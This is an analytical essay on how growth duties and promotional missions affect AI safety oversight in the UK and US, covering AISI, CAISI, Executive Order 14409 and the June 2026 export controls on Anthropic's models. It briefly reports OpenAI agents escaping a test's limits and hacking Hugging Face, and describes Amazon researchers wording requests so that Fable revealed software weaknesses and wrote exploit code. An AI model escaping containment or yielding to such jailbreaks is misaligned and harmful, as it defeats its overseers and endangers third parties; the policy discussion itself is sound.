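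Some of this would help safety. The scan tool in the example became doubtful after an update, so a regulator that approved only the first version would need a way to check later ones. Clear guidance also helps careful companies comply. But the letter also asked each regulator to report annually on how it had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI", and did not ask how many dangerous products it had found or stopped.

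The government is also making other work on growth easier to measure. It publishes a dashboard of regulators' performance, including how long they take over approvals and licences, and ministers now review the main regulators twice a year. In the multitask model, officials shift their effort towards whatever their superiors can measure. Approvals can be faster without being less careful, and businesses told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that speed mattered most to them. But a regulator that spends an extra month investigating a doubtful product will score worse on speed, even if the investigation prevents an accident.

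### The Regulating for Growth Bill

On 13 May 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced a bill to strengthen the growth duty. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), a briefing on the government's planned laws, describes three main changes:

- Leading regulators, including the HSE, would have a stronger growth duty and would have to report on it.
- Ministers would have a statutory power to issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for each regulator.
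- New sandbox powers would let the government temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test products, including AI, in real conditions.

It is unclear how strong the new duty would be. The briefing describes "a clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth" but also states that regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties". A regulator can't put both first when they conflict. David Lunn, the official who gave evidence in February, said the government was considering a duty "akin to" the financial regulators', which would make growth a secondary objective. That is also the most plausible reading of the briefing. Under such a duty, the regulator in the scan example could still suspend the tool but would have to take the cheaper check more seriously.

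Steers would let ministers influence a class of decisions without directing any single one. For example, ministers could define growth in medical devices as faster adoption of AI by hospitals. If the MHRA then considered suspending the scan tool, it would know that doing so went against the government's stated wishes. This would reduce its independence in practice, even though the government promises to protect regulators' "operational independence".

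There is also a good argument for steers. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee thought decisions about which risks the public should bear, and who should bear them, were political and belonged to the government. If ministers want regulators to accept more risk, a published steer at least makes ministers responsible for that choice, whereas a private phone call would leave the regulator to take the blame.

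The sandbox powers could matter more to AI companies than the duty itself. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) explains that they would enable an "AI Growth Lab" for products that current rules hold back. The FCA has run a sandbox for about ten years, but it can relax only its own rules, not Acts of Parliament. Under the bill, the government could modify or suspend other laws for a trial and, if the trial succeeded, quickly make the change permanent.

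A trial can reveal dangers that nobody would find in a laboratory, and is much safer than releasing a product to everyone. The risk is that the people who want the product to succeed also decide whether the trial succeeded. The government plans to choose the first AI trials partly by their strategic value to the UK, which is how a promoter would choose them. The briefing promises strict safeguards and regulatory oversight throughout, but does not specify who could stop a trial or judge its results. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), a paper published by King's College London, suggests that a new UK Innovation Office should oversee trials and get the relevant rules changed when trials succeed. The office would also be responsible for getting innovative products to market, so it would have something close to a dual mandate.

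*The Regulating For Growth Bill* (Carr, 2026) argues for a broad power to make successful trials permanent, because Parliament has too little time to keep the law up to date with technology. Electric scooters, for example, are still illegal on public roads years after ministers proposed a law to deal with them. Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for an earlier regulators bill, fears that a House of Lords committee could weaken this one, because it often objects when a bill would let ministers rewrite Acts of Parliament by order. The objection matters for AI because permanent changes to safety rules made by order would get less debate than an ordinary Act.

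The government had apparently not introduced the bill by the end of November 2026. Its progress report called the bill "upcoming" in July, and Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described it as "proposed" on 25 November. Andy Burnham's government replaced Starmer's after the July report, as Corry and Bevan (2026) describe in *Does the Chancellor have a new approach to regional growth?*, but kept the plan. On 7 September the new chancellor, John Healey, promised sandbox powers ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The strength of the duty will depend on its wording, which ministers could still change.

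### What growth duties have done so far

The financial regulators are the best test of a stronger duty because they have had one since 2023. A former investment minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that "everyone in the system" had opposed it at the time, fearing it would create "untold risks" and distract regulators from protecting consumers (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). The former minister was pleased that the duty had had some effect.

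Others think the growth duty has had too little effect. On 13 June 2025 another House of Lords committee published a report on the two regulators' progress. City AM's *City regulators' growth mandate 'pointless' without major reform* quotes its complaint that an "entrenched culture of risk aversion" had held back their work on growth. The committee wanted a more proportionate approach and a change of culture throughout both organisations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Lords Committee report growing pains clarity and culture change required* (2025).

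One member of that committee offered an explanation in the March debate. Regulators would still take the blame if a serious risk materialised, the member said, so ministers who wanted more risk would have to share the responsibility (Parallel Parliament). This fits the theory of why safety-only bodies refuse too much. A secondary objective gives officials some credit for growth but doesn't reduce the blame they would take for a failed bank.

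The regulators described a modest effect. When McDougall asked those with a clear growth duty what difference it made, they said it let them consider growth alongside consumer protection throughout their strategies. But they had a reason to sound enthusiastic, because they were speaking to the government that wanted this result.

None of this shows whether the objective has made finance more dangerous. The 2025 inquiry examined whether the regulators were doing enough for growth, so it was more likely to find missed opportunities than new risks. Mistakes in financial regulation also take a long time to have consequences. A bank can take on bad loans for years before it fails, so three years without a crisis is weak evidence that the objective is harmless.

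Smakman and Davies found that secondary aims can weaken safety work. They published their comparison in October 2024, only about sixteen months after Parliament created the financial regulators' new objective, so it can provide little evidence of that objective's long-term effects. Medicines regulators have supported their industry for longer, but they are also an imperfect comparison for AI. Patients may benefit from getting a new drug sooner, so helping a drug company can also help the people the regulator protects, but someone harmed by a cyberattack or a faulty hiring tool may get no benefit from the AI product involved.

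The weaker duty in section 108 seems to have changed little. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee called its impact "limited" and cited a survey in which nearly half of regulators did not know how their departments defined growth. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) could not establish a material effect on growth because the two departments in charge lacked the data. An economist told the committee that the evidence of any link between regulation and growth was "pretty slim", except where regulation fixes a failing market.

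Carr doubts that a stronger growth duty would do much better, because most regulators already support growth as far as their other duties allow. Officials once tried to count the legal duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, and gave up at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told Carr that they had so many duties they could justify almost any decision. If so, the growth duty may matter most as an excuse for regulators that already want to approve a doubtful product, since a regulator that wants to refuse one can cite another duty.

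### The government's reply

Ministers insist that the bill "is not about deregulation". Consumer protections and workers' rights would remain, and regulators' main duties would still come first. Some of the wider programme has little to do with safety. The government wants to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year. Business Quarter notes that the government can do much of this by simplifying reports without removing the rules behind them.

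The government also argues that excessive caution can kill people. McDougall gave the example of falls from height, one of the main causes of death at work. Drones could do inspections of pylons and tall buildings that people do now, but aviation rules have limited their use. McDougall wanted regulators to give more weight to missed benefits like this and "err on the side of the reward".

The briefing on the bill makes a similar case for AI in hospitals. In one year, nearly 750,000 patients' scans went unreported for more than four weeks, 31% more than the year before. A four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year, but the number of radiologists is growing by only 3.9%. At those rates, each radiologist would have about 16% more scans to read after five years. The government cites research in which AI outperformed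 78–90% of radiologists, though only on certain prediction tasks.

These figures are a good reason not to suspend the scan tool lightly. If hospitals couldn't read the scans quickly without it, a suspension might cause more deaths than it prevented. But the MHRA exists to protect patients' health, so it could count the harm from delays without any growth duty, just as a workplace safety regulator could count the falls that drones would prevent. A growth duty would only add commercial benefits, such as the company's profits or exports, which should count least when the evidence about safety is incomplete.

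Ministers have not said how much extra risk they would accept. When a member of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee asked McDougall what risks to consumers, workers or the environment the government would permit, McDougall answered that regulators would keep their core functions and balance them with growth. A regulator considering whether to leave a doubtful AI product on sale would still have to guess whether ministers would support that decision, both at the time and after an accident.

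## The UK AI Security Institute and its parent department

The growth duty applies to regulators, so it does not cover the AI Security Institute (AISI), which only tests models. Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted the British AI industry. Andy Burnham's government then moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, but left one minister responsible for both testing and promotion.

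### A tester inside a department for growth

AISI grew out of a government taskforce that began work in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, after the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and was the first government-backed body of its kind, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It was a directorate of DSIT, a team of civil servants inside the department with no statute of its own.

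The AI Security Institute is well equipped for a testing body. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, and the testing was voluntary for developers.

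DSIT's other AI work was mostly promotion. It ran the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a 2025 programme to raise growth through AI, and created growth zones to attract data centres. In April 2026 the government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British firms. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* lists Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that came out of Google DeepMind, as one of these firms. AISI tests Google DeepMind's models.

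One junior minister was responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its safety. The official job description, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, listed "AI Opportunities" and "Tech for Growth" alongside AISI. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the minister who replied also described new growth zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east of England (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)).

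Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, AISI had no dual mandate of its own, because its staff only tested AI while other officials in the department promoted it. Any conflict between the two groups went to the same ministers.

### The change of name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, together with a partnership between the government and the AI company Anthropic, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

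Ministers told Parliament that the new name better described the work the team had always done on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which DSIT dealt with elsewhere (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* nevertheless interpreted the announcement to mean that AISI would stop focusing on bias and free speech.

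Kyle said the work "won't change", and AISI has kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so the new name alone is weak evidence that promotion had taken priority over safety. His statement that the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy" is more revealing. A safety body that has to justify itself by its contribution to growth has some reason to avoid findings that would slow growth.

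AISI's narrower remit matters more if nobody else covers what it leaves out. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and said its gaps leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

### The bill that has not appeared

Ministers once planned to give AISI a legal footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that DSIT wanted a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that runs its own daily business under a minister's oversight. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 included the bill to strengthen the growth duty but not this one.

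Arm's-length status would mainly have made AISI more independent, because a minister would have found it harder to edit its reports or move its staff to other work. But a department would still have funded AISI, and if that department had been DSIT, the money would have come from a department that also promotes AI. Making companies' commitments binding might have mattered more than arm's-length status, since companies could no longer have withdrawn from them at will.

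Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has not ruled out a law. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan went slightly further in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister also recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no law to enforce.

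### The move to the Cabinet Office

On 22 July 2026, the government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that it was breaking up DSIT and moving AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services to the Cabinet Office. Science and support for technology companies went to the business department, which was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November, AISI published a letter by its two directors on a web page that still described AISI as part of DSIT (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

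Narayan is now responsible for AISI as a minister in both departments. His official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, describes the division of the job as follows.

| In the Cabinet Office | In the business department |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | AI Growth Zones |
| AI strategy and the AI Taskforce | Sovereign AI |
| Adoption of AI in the public sector | Adoption of AI across the economy |
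| AI Economics Institute, shared with the Treasury | AI policy, semiconductors, robotics and public computing for research |

Testing and industrial support are now in different departments, which looks like more separation than before. But the same person is minister for both testing and growth zones, and can settle any conflict between the two jobs without leaving a record.

AISI also depends on the promotional side for some of its computing power, which comes from the AI Research Resource, part of the business department's side of Narayan's job. Similarly, until 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development division controlled the money for safety research. There is no sign that anyone has used AISI's access to computing power to put pressure on it.

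AISI is now in the same office as the AI Taskforce, which also promotes AI. The Taskforce has a remit to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity", according to the government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister and also chairs a body promoting growth between Oxford and Cambridge.

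Some people have worked on both AI promotion and AI safety. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked Leung for building up AISI and establishing growth zones across the country. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. This overlap lets someone who understands the risks influence wider policy, but it also gives a senior tester a stake in the promotional programme's success.

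There is a good case for the move. Narayan attends Cabinet, which the previous post did not allow, and AISI is closer to the prime minister, the only person who can overrule every department. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. If the business secretary wanted a growth zone and AISI's evidence counted against the company behind it, other ministers could now hear about the disagreement. However, the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up DSIT would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus just as the department had recovered from the disruption of being set up.

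### What AISI can find out

AISI has the expertise to find dangers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting skilled staff despite paying less than companies do.

AISI's access to new models is much less secure. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). AISI also lost access in September 2026 and got it back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

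AISI also has no right to hear about accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British AI safety. A planned cybersecurity law would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not necessarily cover a model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests.

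### What AISI has published

If a promotional department had silenced its testers, AISI would have published little that AI companies dislike. Its findings from 2026 suggest otherwise:

- AI developers and policymakers who rely on cheap tests may underestimate how dangerous a model is in a cyberattack, as AISI warned in a July briefing (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).
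- Two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the AI Security Institute. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.
- Current safety methods have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as AISI wrote to Burnham in November (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

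None of this helps a company persuade customers that its models are under control. The second finding is also awkward for governments, because it means keeping a dangerous ability in a closed model may gain them only a few months. AISI published the July briefing while it was still part of DSIT, so a parent department that promotes AI does not always suppress bad news.

The November letter is weaker evidence of AISI's freedom. Burnham asked AISI to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and read parts of it to MPs while proposing an international agreement on AI safety (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Developers may not have welcomed the warning, but it supported what the prime minister wanted to do. A harder test would be whether AISI could publish a finding that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious flaw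 in a model that the Cabinet Office had just chosen for the civil service. Since July, AISI has shared a department with the officials who make such choices.

Companies may influence publication more than ministers do. If AISI finds a flaw in an unreleased model and the developer repairs it, publishing the details would teach other developers something but might make the company less willing to share its next model. AISI could reasonably decide not to publish, and nobody outside would know. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained at the November hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

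AISI has not always been quick to answer to Parliament either. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a September letter, Byrne objected that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested. AISI gave evidence to the committee in October.

### A second industry to promote

Some proposals would give AISI promotional work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and certify AI for others. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Under their proposal, AISI would improve its free testing software and help the government decide which firms are good enough for sensitive work.

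This would be less dangerous than promoting AI developers, because testing firms sell more when customers and governments demand more safety. But AISI would have to judge the quality of firms it was also trying to help, and a certificate from a weak tester could be worse than none. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would leave certification to a separate accreditation body, which avoids part of this conflict. They also acknowledge that the work would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

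### The untested power to refuse

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. AISI cannot block a release, so its good record on publication cannot show how it would behave if a finding automatically cost a developer months of sales. Officials willing to publish a general warning might hesitate to refuse a release when the company, its investors and the minister for growth zones would all want an explanation.

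The committee wants the government to have powers to restrict or halt the use of dangerous models, and thinks ministers who answer to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. Currently, the obvious minister to hold these powers would be Narayan, who is also responsible for the spread of AI through the economy. Japan had a similar arrangement before Fukushima, when the trade minister signed reactor licences. Parliament could give the powers to AISI instead, but companies might then become more guarded with its testers. A separate licensing body that had to publish its response to AISI's findings would avoid both problems, though it would need its own experts to understand the findings.

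A British law could make access to new models a condition of selling them in Britain, but most leading developers are American or Chinese. If the US government again told American companies to withhold their models, the companies would have to choose between obeying it and selling in Britain, a much smaller market.

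## The US Commerce Department as promoter and tester of AI

The US Commerce Department is responsible for both promoting and testing AI, as a single minister is in Britain. It also controls exports. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, and the company withdrew both from the market. Although the department's mission is economic growth, it restricted the products of a company that investors valued at $965 billion.

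### Five jobs in one department

The department's clearest promotional job is selling American AI abroad. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025), President Trump told the commerce secretary to set up an American AI Exports Program for complete packages of American AI technology. The department also works against regulation at home. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that curbs the states' ability to regulate AI, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. The order has the department identify state AI laws it considers onerous.

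Three other jobs relate more directly to safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technology needs an export licence, NIST helps to write technical standards, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests models. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives the department a role in nearly two fifths of its recommendations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

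These jobs can conflict, and the same secretary is responsible for all of them. Suppose CAISI found that a popular American model was good at planning cyberattacks. The finding could support a state law that the department had listed as onerous. It could also justify an export restriction, or deter the foreign customers the export programme was trying to win.

Before June 2026, the department's decisions on export controls had mostly favoured industry. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's main rule on AI exports because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). By July 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had gone nine months without adding anyone to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P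 Global (2026). Diplomacy could explain that gap just as well as a wish to promote the industry.

### CAISI's instructions, line by line

When Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the Department of Commerce published six instructions for the new centre.

| Instruction to CAISI | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for making AI systems more secure, and help industry write voluntary standards | Safety and industry |
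| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Safety |
| Assess American and rival AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Competition |
| Look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Security against foreign products |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on testing | Safety |
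| Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards | Industry |

The statement also makes CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. Safety work therefore makes up much of the list, and it continued after the name change. But the list does not cover what CAISI should do if an American model turns out to be dangerous, or require it to publish the result.

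The last instruction could put CAISI's staff in an awkward position. If they found that a model gave useful help with a nerve agent, they would understand better than most people why a European regulator might want developers to test for that ability. But they would still have instructions to oppose a European rule requiring those tests if the department thought it burdensome.

### CAISI in 2026

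CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much.

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

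On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* adds that older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in an updated form, so CAISI now had arrangements with five leading developers. NIST said the new terms reflected Lutnick's directives. Later that month the department deleted the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason. Two people told Transformer that the testing continued.

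In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Some work on Chinese models still appeared, including a July assessment by CAISI and its British counterpart of Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. But CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, as Representative Ro Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate". Protecting American products would have given the department no reason to hide such findings, so promotion can't be the whole explanation for the halt.

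Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still acting head when Khanna wrote on 13 August.

In the autumn, control began to move towards the White House. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a presidential task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House emerged the same month.

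### Executive Order 14409

At the start of his second term, Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety test results. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had been expected to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the signed order reduced the government's maximum time with a model from the draft's 90 days to 30.

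The order gives the main work to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, design secret tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, and the order does not name CAISI. NIST's director advises on the design of the tests, but that advice goes through the commerce secretary, who heads a department that promotes the industry. BGR found that the secretary was a late addition, and that the May draft had the director advise directly.

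Companies don't have to take part. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask whether its model is covered, may lend the model to the government, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order states that its section on models does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing them, but it does not ban such licences. It also leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later.

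The order brings some separation, because the NSA is not responsible for helping AI companies grow. But the agency has other interests, and was reportedly already using an early version of Mythos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria.

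The order's tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was bad at cyberattacks but good at designing pathogens would fall outside them. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

The administration had completed the still unpublished framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

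### How Mythos and Fable went offline

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with stronger safeguards.

| Date in June 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards |
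| 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received Lutnick's letter imposing export controls, and withdrew both models by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 | Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 | Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day |

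Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even a foreigner who worked for Anthropic in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone's access to both models.

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries would use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, and that an expert said the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because people use these models over the internet and Anthropic does not ship them.

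### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letter, but several people outside the department pushed for it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) is the fullest reconstruction and draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. Jassy raised the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials there sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

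The NSA had wanted emergency controls before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's source said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

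Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were among the officials on calls with Anthropic on 12 June, according to IAPP's summary of a Politico report. One person who took part in or knew of the calls described export controls as "a last resort". The Commerce Department did not consult the State, Defense and Energy departments as it would for an ordinary licence application. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that this kind of letter did not require such consultation.

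Pressure to lift the controls also came from outside the department. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the model's expected return reports that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable in late June. The commerce secretary thus shared influence with other officials over both stopping the models and bringing them back.

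### The evidence against Fable

Amazon's researchers had worded their requests so that Fable pointed out several weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that less capable models, including rivals' products, could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried could write the same code (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

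Most of this account comes from Anthropic or people it had briefed, and the government may have had secret evidence. An administration source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by pausing access. The concern about who was using Mythos would also have been reasonable even if Amazon's discovery was minor. But the letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the government explained the bypass, or jailbreak, only verbally.

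Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which CAISI's tests had little influence, or with Anthropic's account of CAISI's views. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts thought well of safeguards that the secretary had treated as inadequate. CAISI's own assessment could have settled the matter, but by then the administration had stopped it from publishing such assessments.

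Anthropic got the controls lifted partly by training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for research and quick warnings about jailbreaks. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). He did not publish a standard that other companies could use to check their models.

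### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had by then been showing the model to the government for about a month. The offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

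Lutnick's role is less clear. He spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant agency had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware cites sources who described the call as a warning not to release the model without approval.

On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become permanent. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. It found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one.

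CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A source told Axios that the government had given a "green light", but a White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

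CAISI seems to have had more influence here than in June's first decision, since the wide release came after its tests. Outsiders can't tell what CAISI found or whether the changes made the model safer.

### How much the refusal proves

The Commerce Department has shown that a department with a mission to promote an industry can still refuse it something, even when the refusal does the industry real harm. That is the hardest test of a safety regulator. Fable was offline for almost three weeks while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Developers' automated work stopped halfway through, and some companies switched to rival models.

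Anthropic was an unusually easy company to refuse, however. It had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration had already put it on a national security blacklist. A company that the administration liked would be a fairer test, and OpenAI comes closer to that. The delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only motive, but OpenAI faced only a request and a short delay, while Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties.

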